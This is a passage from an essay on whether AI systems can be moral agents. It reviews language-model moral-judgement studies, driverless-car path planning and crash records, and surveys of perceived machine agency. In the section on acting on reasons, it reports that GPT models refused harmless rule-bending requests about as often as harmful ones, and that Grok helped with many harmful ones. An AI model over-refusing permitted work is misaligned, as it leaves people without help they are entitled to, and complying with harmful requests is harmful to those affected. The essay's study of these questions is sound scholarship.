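Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters came relatively close to human preferences. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models put too much weight on particular principles.

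Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models from 2024 or earlier in more than 100 languages. They compared the models' choices with 40 million human responses from over 200 countries and found that most models did not agree strongly with people. Agreement was about as strong in languages with little written material as in widely used ones. Their conclusion sounds more negative than Ahmad and Takemoto's, but the two teams used different models and questions, and there is no standard for how close a match counts as agreement.

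Matching the human choices exactly would not be a moral achievement. Those choices favoured people of high social status, a preference that many users rejected when they could state their views directly. A model that ignored status would match the human choices less closely than one that shared the bias, but it would be closer to what people say they want. Similarly, larger models come closer to the human choices, which is unsurprising because they are generally better at predicting what people write. They could do this without understanding any better whether a choice is right.

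All the models in these crash studies are at least two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The problem with using human choices as the standard applies to any model.

### When the wording changes the verdict

Suppose a model saves five pedestrians when researchers label the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2", but saves one pedestrian when they use "A" and "B", even though the reasons for saving the five are the same. Oh and Demberg looked for this kind of instability in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They adapted Takemoto's scenarios, corrected an imbalance in how he had generated them, and made small changes to the labels that left the meaning intact. Even very subtle changes could alter their conclusions about what a model preferred.

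To check whether the models had misunderstood the format of the question, Oh and Demberg gave them tasks in a similar format that were not dilemmas. The larger models could follow the format, so the researchers concluded that these models had failed either to represent the values involved or to reason about them in combination. A small version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, also sometimes failed to follow the instructions.

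Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in the first study of *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave realistic dilemmas to several models from 2024 or earlier and to 285 Americans. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In a later study, most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant in the context.

Because of this second bias, a model can give opposite advice about the same situation depending on how the question is phrased. If a nurse who has noticed a colleague's mistake asks whether she should report it, the model might answer no. If she asks whether she should keep quiet about it, the model might also answer no. Cheung and colleagues found evidence that the biases probably came from the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, not from the text it first learned to predict.

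These findings bear on whether a model responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's test keeps the process the same and changes the reasons, to see whether the agent would act differently. Keeping the reasons the same and changing something else is just as informative. If the answer changes, the reasons did not determine it. In List's terms, the model's representation of the five pedestrians did not make the difference to its choice, because the model had the same representation both times and chose differently.

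How much we can learn from a label's effect on a model's answer depends on the case. If the options are almost equally good, a very small influence can change the answer, even if the model responds strongly to reasons in other cases. A label that changes whether a model saves two adults or two slightly older adults is therefore much less worrying than one that changes whether it saves five people or one. Researchers should report these cases separately, because an overall rate of inconsistency hides the difference.

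People are inconsistent too. More of them will drop a man through a trapdoor than push him off a bridge, and Bigman and Gray's respondents were less in favour of equal treatment when its description mentioned killing. If responding to irrelevant wording ruled out moral agency, no human would be a moral agent. *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb's teaching slides for a course on AI and moral agency, includes a student's question about whether humans could meet the standard we set for language models. Humans probably couldn't meet a standard of perfect consistency.

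But human inconsistency doesn't show that the models respond to reasons well enough. Cheung and colleagues found that the models' biases were stronger than those of people tested on the same dilemmas. People can also often correct an inconsistency once somebody points it out. The nurse could show the model both of its answers and ask which one it endorses. If it gave a reason for reporting the mistake and then applied that reason however she phrased later questions, that would be some evidence that it can recognise and repair its own inconsistency. If it apologised but went on answering "no" to everything, the apology would be very little evidence of that ability.

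### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, which helps make sense of much of this research. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs by any means. Moral competence is producing them *because of* the morally relevant considerations. The table of approved crash verdicts performs perfectly without having any moral competence. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, that talk of AI's moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

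Haas and colleagues identify three difficulties in testing for competence:

- *The facsimile problem.* A model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. It has probably read the standard dilemmas along with many discussions of them, so it can give a good answer from memory.
- *Moral multidimensionality.* Many considerations can affect whether an act is right, and their importance depends on the context. A model has to distinguish them from details that don't matter.
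- *Moral pluralism.* Reasonable people and cultures differ about some moral questions, so a test cannot always have one correct answer.

To address the facsimile problem, they propose questions that models are unlikely to have seen and that resemble familiar cases in misleading ways. In one example, a man is infertile and his father donates sperm so that he and his partner can have a child. The child will genetically be the man's half-brother. This may sound like incest, and a model that relies on that resemblance might condemn it.

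Moore and Gottlieb give two versions of the story. In one, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents. The genetic relationships are the same in both, but only the first involves deception and a sexual demand. A model that condemned both versions equally, with the same remark about incest, would have missed these differences, which are most of what matters morally.

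Haas and colleagues also recommend putting the same question in different wordings and formats. They cite a case in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers depending on whether the question was multiple-choice or asked for a short answer in the model's own words. They say researchers should change relevant and irrelevant details separately to test whether a model picks out the right considerations. They also suggest that countries may eventually need to cooperate on tests suited to different cultures.

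### Changing one detail at a time

The test for relevant details could work as follows. A woman tells her husband that she has to work late, when she is really either preparing a surprise party for him or gambling away their savings. She lies on either a Monday or a Tuesday. Her reason for lying is morally relevant, but the day is not. The two reasons and two days give four stories, and a researcher asks two models about each story 100 times. The figures below are invented.

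| Story | Model A answers "wrong" | Model B answers "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Party, Monday | 4% | 10% |
| Party, Tuesday | 6% | 50% |
| Gambling, Monday | 94% | 50% |
| Gambling, Tuesday | 96% | 90% |

To find the effect of her reason for lying, we average over the two days. Model A calls the lie wrong 95% of the time when she is gambling and 5% of the time when she is planning a party, a difference of 90 percentage points. Changing Monday to Tuesday makes a difference of only 2 points. For Model B, both differences are 40 points, so the day of the week affects its answers as much as her reason does.

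If the researcher had used only the first and last stories, Model B would have looked almost as good as Model A, because it condemned the gambling on Tuesday 90% of the time and the party on Monday only 10% of the time. The researcher could see its weakness only by varying the details independently.

Model A might still be using a shortcut, such as treating any lie about a party as harmless. The researcher could add that the husband has a heart condition and that his doctor has told the family never to startle him. Planning the party would then be a reason for concern. The researcher could also make the day matter by adding that the wife has promised to look after her sick mother-in-law on Tuesdays, so that staying out breaks a promise only on Tuesdays. A model that had learned to ignore days of the week would miss this. The more often a model gets such changes right in situations it has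 not seen, the less plausible it is that it relies on a shortcut.

### What researchers have tested so far

Most studies of language models have not used tests like this. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 37 (54%) used artificial dilemmas and 14 used real-life cases. All but one of the 69 papers assessed the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with some standard answer.

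Almost all the papers also gave the models cases in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant features. A typical question might be whether a manager should dismiss an employee who stole medicine for her sick son. A real manager might have to work out the theft and the illness from a stock list, a few absences and a remark in the corridor. Snoswell and colleagues estimate, though they haven't measured it, that researchers who package cases in this way do 99% of the work for the model, and their complaint is fair. They found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information, and only three that tested whether models could recognise when they needed to know more.

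The survey also found that researchers in 33 papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the justification was the real basis of the verdict. A model might write that it opposes dismissing the employee because her son is ill, and give the same verdict when there is no son. Researchers could easily check this by removing the son from the story, and without such a check, a good justification is only more evidence of performance.

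Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to test more of the process of moral judgement by scoring answers on five abilities: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising what information is missing. They compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers, using judges who did not know who or what had written each answer.

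MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that the models generally did better than the non-experts on ordinary short cases. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was ahead on four of the five abilities. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did worse than the human participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was one of the models whose results dropped.

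A newer experiment casts doubt on that second result. Lazar, one of the researchers, points out in his 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the original study used only twelve cases. His group has since generated 1,000 cases and asked models to list the morally relevant features of each one. They then added irrelevant details, diversions or a surrounding chat transcript and asked again. Capable models' lists hardly changed, but the additions completely confused a very small model with half a billion parameters. Lazar concludes that the ability to pick out what matters in a short written case "basically seems solved", though he acknowledges that the test may have been too easy.

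The first experiment compared models with people, and the second compared each model with itself across two versions of a case. A model that missed the same important fact in both versions would therefore do well on the second test. The researchers also told the models to look for morally relevant features, so the models did not have to detect a moral question unprompted. Lazar's group has begun similar work with 190 video clips, which contain many more irrelevant details than a short text, but he says it does not yet support definite conclusions.

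*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assessed reasoning on a larger scale, using 1,000 moral cases. For each case, experts wrote a rubric listing points that good reasoning should include or avoid, and gave the more important points more weight. A rubric for the nurse's dilemma might award points for considering the risk to patients and for suggesting that she first speak to her colleague. The experts didn't have to decide on a single correct verdict, since two answers could reach different conclusions and both earn high marks. The study also found that a model's results on mathematics, coding and science did not predict its results on moral reasoning.

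The best models scored about 60% to 70%, but nobody had measured how well people would do under the same conditions. Lazar and the researcher Menghang Zhu noticed that the experts had received instructions for writing a rubric, while the models had received only the case. When they gave models the experts' task, scores on the model-written rubrics rose as high as 89%. These rubrics contained fewer ambiguous points than the human ones. When the researchers removed ambiguities from the human rubrics, the models' scores on those also improved.

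The original scores therefore probably understated how well the models could reason about a written case. The 89% should also be read with some caution, because models may tend to give weight to the same things, and a rubric written by one model could omit points that another model also misses. The improvement with the clearer human rubrics is better evidence, because people chose the criteria in those rubrics.

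### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. Almost all the experiments so far concern the ability. A person can write an excellent essay on honesty and still cheat on her taxes, and Snoswell and colleagues think current models similarly understand morality much better than they behave.

Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali came closer to testing behaviour in a recent project. They wrote requests for help getting round a rule. In some cases, the rule was unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose it, and helping would harm nobody. In others, the model had a good reason to refuse. A model that responded to these reasons would refuse much more often in the second group.

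OpenAI's GPT models refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok helped with many of the harmful requests as well as the harmless ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two groups better, though they also refused some requests they should have granted. Lazar blames the GPT models' behaviour on training and OpenAI's Model Spec, not a lack of ability.

This result is useful because a refusal is something the model does, not only a verdict on what somebody else should do. It also shows why a good safety record is weak evidence of competence, since a model can have a good record by refusing everything suspicious, like the imagined model that refused every request containing the word "poison".

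Another of his group's experiments tested whether a model's preferences were consistent. The researchers wrote sets of seven statements in which one good feature steadily increased. For example, a charity might vaccinate 10 children, then 50, then 100. A model compared each version with the same alternative, such as keeping a local museum open. If a model prefers vaccinating more children, it should choose the charity at least as often when the number goes up. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for keeping to this order. A base model, which had learned only to predict text, scored 10%.

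Training therefore made the models' preferences much more coherent, though far from completely so. This bears on Keshet's claim that a language model cannot treat its conflicting statements about promises as binding. The results support his suspicion that models' commitments are not stable across every subject, but they also suggest that training can make those commitments more stable. Lazar's group also found less coherence on subjects further from the models' safety training. They have yet to test whether the training fails to carry over to unfamiliar subjects. Such a failure would be a serious problem for a machine that has to act in new situations.

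### What a pass would establish

Suppose a future model does well on all these tests. It changes its verdicts when relevant facts change but not when irrelevant ones do, even in unfamiliar cases. It notices moral questions without being prompted, its justifications predict its later answers, and it acts on its verdicts when carrying out a task. That would be good evidence that it was morally competent across the range of situations tested, and a sceptic could no longer claim that it only matches words or repeats what most people say.

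This would satisfy a large part of what Fischer and Ravizza mean by responding to reasons. It would also be evidence for several of the abilities that Semler and Hills associate with moral understanding, such as applying a reason to a new case. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it, and that this is why we need the tests. Lazar is more optimistic about current models, at least when they reason about individual written cases. Part of their disagreement may be about how much competence requires, since Lazar also thinks models still fall short in coherence and behaviour.

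But competence is not the same as moral agency. Véliz could accept every result and still say that the model values nothing because it feels nothing. None of the tests measures feeling, and a model could learn from human writing how someone who cared would respond. Hakli and Mäkelä could also accept the results. They grant their imagined robots every capacity and object only to where the robots' values came from, so for them the relevant evidence is the model's history.

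The tests also do not settle whether a model can be held responsible. We blame a careless nurse partly because we think she could have taken more care and can answer for not having done so. If a competent model gives one terrible piece of advice, its record shows that it usually recognises the relevant reasons. It may make sense to demand that the model answer for the advice, or only that its developers do. That depends on what responsibility requires, and philosophers have long disagreed about this.

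## How driverless cars act in real emergencies

A language model judges a crash that someone has described to it, whereas a driverless car has to work out from its sensors what is happening, and what it does next may hurt someone. Its software chooses a movement quite differently from how a person chooses in a trolley case, and the crashes on record mostly raise moral questions other than whom to hit.

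### How a car chooses a movement

Designs differ, but a typical system repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. *Detect.* Cameras, radar and laser sensors measure the surroundings, and software turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds.
2. *Predict.* The software estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds, and how probable each position is.
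3. *Generate paths.* It produces many possible paths for the car, which differ in speed and steering.
4. *Score.* It gives each path a cost, which goes up with the risk of a collision, lost time and uncomfortable braking.
5. *Act.* The car starts along the path with the lowest cost.
6. *Repeat.* A fraction of a second later, new measurements arrive and the software starts again, so the car usually follows only the beginning of any path.

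The risk of a collision is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, with harm rated from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible). Suppose an empty driverless taxi is going down a narrow street when a cyclist swerves in front of it. A motorcyclist is coming the other way. The taxi can brake in its lane, or brake and steer left.

| Path | Person at risk | Probability of collision | Harm | Risk |
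|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Cyclist | 10% | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| Brake and steer left | Motorcyclist | 4% | 0.6 | 0.024 |

If nothing else affects the score, the taxi steers left. A tenth of a second later, the sensors get a better view of the motorcyclist, and the software raises the probability of hitting her from 4% to 6%. The risk of steering left is now 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the taxi stays in its lane. The taxi would also stay in its lane if the probability remained at 4% but the estimated harm rose from 0.6 to 0.8, perhaps because the motorcycle was going faster than it first seemed.

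The software gave the two riders' lives equal weight both times, and an estimate changed by two percentage points. Someone who saw only the outcome might wrongly think that the taxi was programmed to value one rider's life above the other's.

### Ethical principles in the score

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built moral principles into this kind of scoring. Their software estimates harm from facts such as the speeds and masses of the road users, the angle of impact and whether a person is inside a vehicle. Unlike the voting system that learned from the Moral Machine, it does not consider age or gender.

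It first sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, and uses such a path only if there is no better one. It would stay behind a group of cyclists, for example, if overtaking them were too dangerous. Four more principles then affect the cost of the remaining paths:

- The *Bayes* principle favours a low average risk across all road users.
- The *equality* principle favours small differences between their risks.
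- The *maximin* principle favours the path on which the worst harm anyone could suffer is smallest, however improbable that harm is.
- The *responsibility* principle gives somewhat less weight to the risk of people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

These principles can conflict even in the simple taxi example. On the first set of estimates, steering left has a lower average risk for the two riders than braking in lane (0.012 against 0.015) and a smaller difference between them (0.024 against 0.030), but its worst possible harm is greater (0.6 against 0.3). If the software adds up the three numbers, the total is 0.636 for steering left and 0.345 for braking, so the taxi brakes. The maximin principle outweighs the others because it does not account for how unlikely the worst harm is.

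To compensate, Geisslinger and colleagues raise the worst harm to a power, which shrinks it. If the power is 10, the worst harm adds only about 0.006 to the total for steering left and almost nothing to the total for braking. The totals become 0.042 and 0.045, so the taxi steers towards the motorcyclist. Whoever sets the power has decided which rider to put at risk, probably without imagining either of them. Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights in their tests and said that society should settle the real values.

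Researchers ran ethical driving software through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, alongside a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk. The highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical version, and the car's own risk was about the same. In the simulated accidents, however, the two versions did similar amounts of harm to pedestrians and cyclists, perhaps because there were few accidents. The simulated road users also never reacted to the car, so the researchers could not test the responsibility principle.

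Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this software calculates everybody's risk from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its path is already planned, but the other driver doesn't know what it is. They tested software that also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's movements. In 683 simulated scenarios, the car's own risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher than that of a car programmed to consider only its own risk, and the risk to each other road user was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. Software that considered only other people's risk did worst overall because it put the car in so much danger.

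Tolksdorf and colleagues call the car's estimate of its own predictability a form of "self-reflection". That is too generous, because the researchers entered the other road users' uncertainty by hand. Taking that number into account is useful, but it doesn't involve the car thinking about itself.

### Value functions and trolley choices

In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), Heather Roff, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argues that the public debate has focused on the wrong decisions. She describes a car as making a long series of choices without ever knowing the full state of the world. It picks actions by the total reward it expects from them, calculated with a formula called a value function, and counts later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. Her example is a tired writer who would enjoy a nap now but would get more sleep overall by drinking a coffee, finishing the paper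 and going to bed early.

A driverless car that slows down beside a row of parked vans loses a few seconds, and slowing helps only if someone steps out. The penalty designers set for lost time therefore affects how the car drives on every street, while a rule for trolley cases would hardly ever apply. Roff adds that engineers cannot train a car to resolve dilemmas correctly until somebody has specified the correct answers, and philosophers have not agreed on them.

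She is right about which decisions matter most. But a value function also has to weigh a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's, so part of the trolley question remains, with risks of harm instead of certain harm.

Roff also calls the car a non-moral agent and thinks it would be absurd to say that it has an obligation not to kill. Her better reason is that a moral agent understands concepts and can tell when a serious moral demand outweighs a trivial one, and in 2018 she thought AI systems were far from this. Language models have since made that claim debatable for AI in general, but it is still plausible for software that only scores and compares possible paths. The fact that the car makes a series of uncertain choices doesn't support her view, because human drivers do the same.

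Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the best-documented driverless taxis, says it uses both "fast" and "slow" AI to predict what other road users will do (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*). William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that the cars drive by "the rules of the road that we give them". The cars therefore seem to combine learned predictions with rules that people chose. To judge the values behind their driving, the public would also need to know how the software weighs risk to one person against risk to another.

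### The safety record

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. At the time, companies had to report even minor scrapes that most human drivers wouldn't report, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 203 over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

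Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than the human rate, partly because nearly half the Waymos that crashed were empty, which left fewer people to injure. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives results by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

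The study included too few collisions with pedestrians (one) and cyclists (three) to show whether Waymo's cars were safer for them. The company's own figures cover more driving. By the end of 2025, Waymo had counted five crashes that injured pedestrians in 170.7 million driverless miles, compared with an expected 66 for human drivers. It calculated this from crash reports it must file with the government, which makes the figure easier to trust than most company statistics.

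Other drivers seem to cause most crashes involving Waymos. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, often while the Waymo was waiting at a light or stop sign. In another 24, somebody ran into a Waymo from a different direction. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and in four the fault was mixed or unclear.

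When the cars made mistakes, they were usually too cautious. In October 2025, a Waymo strayed onto a freeway it was not approved to use and stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to get round it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Stopping may put other people at risk, even though it feels like the safe choice.

### Whether a car has ever chosen between victims

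There seems to be no publicly documented case in which a driverless car's software chose to hit one person rather than another. None of the 78 crashes fits that description.

The nearest real case to a trolley dilemma involved a human decision. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver in Mountain View, California, who took control when another car suddenly moved towards the Waymo. The resulting collision injured a motorcyclist. Waymo's chief executive, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), said the software had been tracking both vehicles. In Waymo's simulation, the self-driving car slowed down, moved slightly within its lane and hit nobody. The company was simulating its own product, but the result illustrates how an apparent dilemma can disappear when a driver notices more.

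In December 2025, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes after a dog entered the road, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo may have reduced the danger to an animal by increasing the danger to people, a trade-off most Moral Machine respondents would have opposed. But there is no evidence in the account that the software compared the risk to the dog with the risk to the driver behind.

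Even if a car did choose between victims, outsiders might never find out, because they would see the path it took but not how it scored the paths it rejected. Teoh and colleagues also found that companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the crash descriptions. Less dramatically, cars distribute risk between people all the time. For example, a car that moves left to give a cyclist more room also moves closer to oncoming traffic.

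### Tempe and San Francisco

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle", and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time the label changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for a second to guard against false alarms. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at her phone.

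The car failed at detection and prediction, so it never had an accurate description of what it was about to do. Better moral principles in the scoring step would therefore not have saved her. People made the moral mistakes earlier, when they put on public roads a car that could not recognise someone crossing in the wrong place, and relied on one bored operator to make up for it.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and that the car was programmed to move out of traffic after one.

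Pulling over is a sensible rule after a minor collision, but before moving, a human driver who had just seen a woman land in front of the car would wonder where she had gone. A collision in Dallas in August 2026 began in a similar way to the Cruise case. A man died after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

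A simple rule against moving after a crash would not work either. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a Waymo while it was moving. The car braked, but a wheel ran onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move because of what happened to Cruise. Staying still would have protected the woman in San Francisco, but it kept the wheel on the teenager's foot. A driver who understood that the aim was to avoid hurting the person under the car would have known what to do in both cases.

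### The child in Santa Monica

The clearest recent case happened outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger was travelling at 17 mph past five vehicles lined up at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and ran between it and the SUV in front, into the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the side of the road with minor injuries.

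Waymo says the car detected the child as soon as she emerged. KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to TechSpot, Waymo also said that a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, so the car was not speeding, but the collision happened only about 40 feet beyond a 15 mph zone. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which notes that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The regulator is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those circumstances. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not announced a probable cause.

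### Whether a crash was unavoidable

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo's comparison with a human driver starts too late. He explains in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the company's model calculates how quickly a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger would react once the child was visible. The model leaves out what a careful driver would have done before that. Such a driver might already have slowed down, because a child running out from between cars is predictable at school drop-off.

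Based on the company's own numbers, a slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Over a given distance, steady braking takes the same amount off the *square* of a car's speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to about 6, and 17² − 6² = 253. A car braking from 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, would have had only 15² = 225 to lose, so with the same force from the same point it would have stopped before it reached the girl. This is a rough estimate, and she might have been in a slightly different place by then.

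Riggs defends the car by arguing that Waymos follow the speed limit near schools and many humans do not. He may be right that a typical driver would have hit the girl harder. Teoh and colleagues distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person could drive. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis should compare them with typical drivers. But when we ask whether somebody was at fault, we usually compare them with a careful driver. If a woman hit a child, we would not excuse her just because most people drive worse.

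Koopman's argument also changes what we can learn from a crash dilemma. A trolley case begins after the brakes have failed, when every option is bad. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* (2016) reported the engineers' view that a car in that position has already gone wrong. They were too optimistic if they meant that good driving prevents every dilemma, since a truck can cross into your lane however carefully you drive. But in Santa Monica the important choice was probably the car's speed a few seconds earlier, when nobody was in its path and there was no dilemma yet.

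The ethical software that Geisslinger and colleagues tested might not have made that choice any better. It adds up the risks only to road users it has detected, so a child hidden behind an SUV does not raise the calculated risk of driving fast. To slow down for her, the software would need to include some probability that an undetected child is there.

A driverless car with a good overall record may still handle a particular setting badly. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists a January 2026 case in which a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up students. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the regulator opened a query that could lead to a recall of 2,895 Waymo vehicles over such violations. Koopman thinks the available data suggest the cars may be about ten times worse than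 human drivers around school buses, while Waymo has said they are better.

### What driving can show about moral agency

At most, crash rates measure moral performance. Better brakes would lower a human driver's crash rate without improving her character. The 48 rear-end collisions are mainly evidence about the drivers who hit the Waymos.

How a car adjusts its driving is more informative. Engineers could test this the way researchers have tested language models, by changing one detail at a time. In a simulation, a car might pass the same line of parked vehicles outside a school with and without children on the pavement, and with and without a speed-limit sign. If only the sign affects its speed, the car is following a rule. If it also slows down for the children, or for a football rolling out between two vehicles, it is responding to something closer to the reason for the rule. A car that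 did this in many unfamiliar situations would have some of the reasons-responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza describe.

A driverless car could still do all this without understanding why an injured child matters, because a high enough penalty for hitting people would produce the same driving. A bad crash also cannot prove that a machine is not a moral agent, because the operator in Tempe was a moral agent even while she was looking at her phone.

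Unlike the car, the operator could explain why she had looked away and recognise that she should not have. After the crash in Santa Monica, a Waymo employee in Michigan called 911, Waymo published an explanation, and investigators questioned the company. The car could supply a record of its speed and what its sensors detected, but someone at Waymo has to explain why 17 mph seemed slow enough.

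## Studies of whether people treat machines as moral agents

People blame driverless cars for crashes, even though the cars can't answer for them. Psychologists study such reactions as perceived moral agency, the extent to which people regard something as able to do right or wrong and to be responsible for it. In principle, people could see a machine as a moral agent when it isn't one, or fail to see it as one when it is.

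### Direct questions and indirect signs

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured perceived moral agency by asking people about it directly. They showed each of 975 US participants descriptions and pictures of 13 things from a list of 26, which included ChatGPT, a robot vacuum cleaner, a cat and a plate. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how morally wrong it would be for each thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The average of the two ratings was its moral agency score.

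An adult human scored 94. A Tesla with self-driving software scored 55, the highest of the 14 AI systems and about the same as a chimpanzee. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat, and the vacuum cleaner scored 23. A corporation scored well above all the AI systems.

The plate scored 9, and since hardly anyone can believe that a plate does wrong, small differences near the bottom of the scale probably mean very little. The question about harm may also have measured how much damage a thing could do. Participants rated Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, highest of any AI system for planning and self-control but fairly low for moral agency, perhaps because it can deceive other players but can't physically hurt anyone.

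Tok, Powell and Guellaï reviewed 36 studies in *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (2026). Because few researchers have used direct scales, they also counted indirect signs of perceived moral agency, such as blame. They found that perceived moral agency depends on the machine (its appearance, how researchers present it and whether it behaves like a human), the person judging it (for example, their age), the culture, and the situation (for example, whether it is military or otherwise high-stakes). They conclude that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines, which fits the Tesla's score.

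However, blame is an unreliable sign that people see a machine as a moral agent. In the crash experiments of *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants generally saw more moral agency in a human driver than in an AI, but condemned the AI more strongly. A researcher who measured only condemnation might have concluded that participants saw more agency in the AI. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes over 80 experiments suggesting that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. People also judge ordinary tools such as ladders by outcomes, so someone who blames a car for a crash may mean little more than that it is a bad car.

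Another approach is to let people reject the idea of judging a machine morally. *AI in the Sky* describes surveys about a missile strike that would hit a terrorist compound but might kill a child. When an artificial intelligence had to decide, 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about it, but only 51% were comfortable judging an autonomous drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same norms to the machines as to a human drone pilot, but blamed the machines and the pilot differently. A study that asks everyone for a blame rating would fail to identify the many people who think the question makes no sense.

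### Blame for driverless cars

In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether people and language models blame a machine more than a human driver for the same crash. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and treated each new chat as a separate participant.

Chu and colleagues' first study repeated an earlier experiment in which 325 people in China read about a semi-automated car that killed a pedestrian. Some read that the human driver had caused the crash, and others that the automated system had. For another study, Chu and colleagues wrote a new story so that the models could not have memorised people's answers to it. In this story, a supermarket's vehicle, driven by either a human or a machine, swerves to avoid a car that suddenly changes lanes. The supermarket's vehicle then goes out of control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. The table gives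 average blame on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Crash | Who judged it | Blame if a human was driving | Blame if a machine was driving |
|---|---|---|---|
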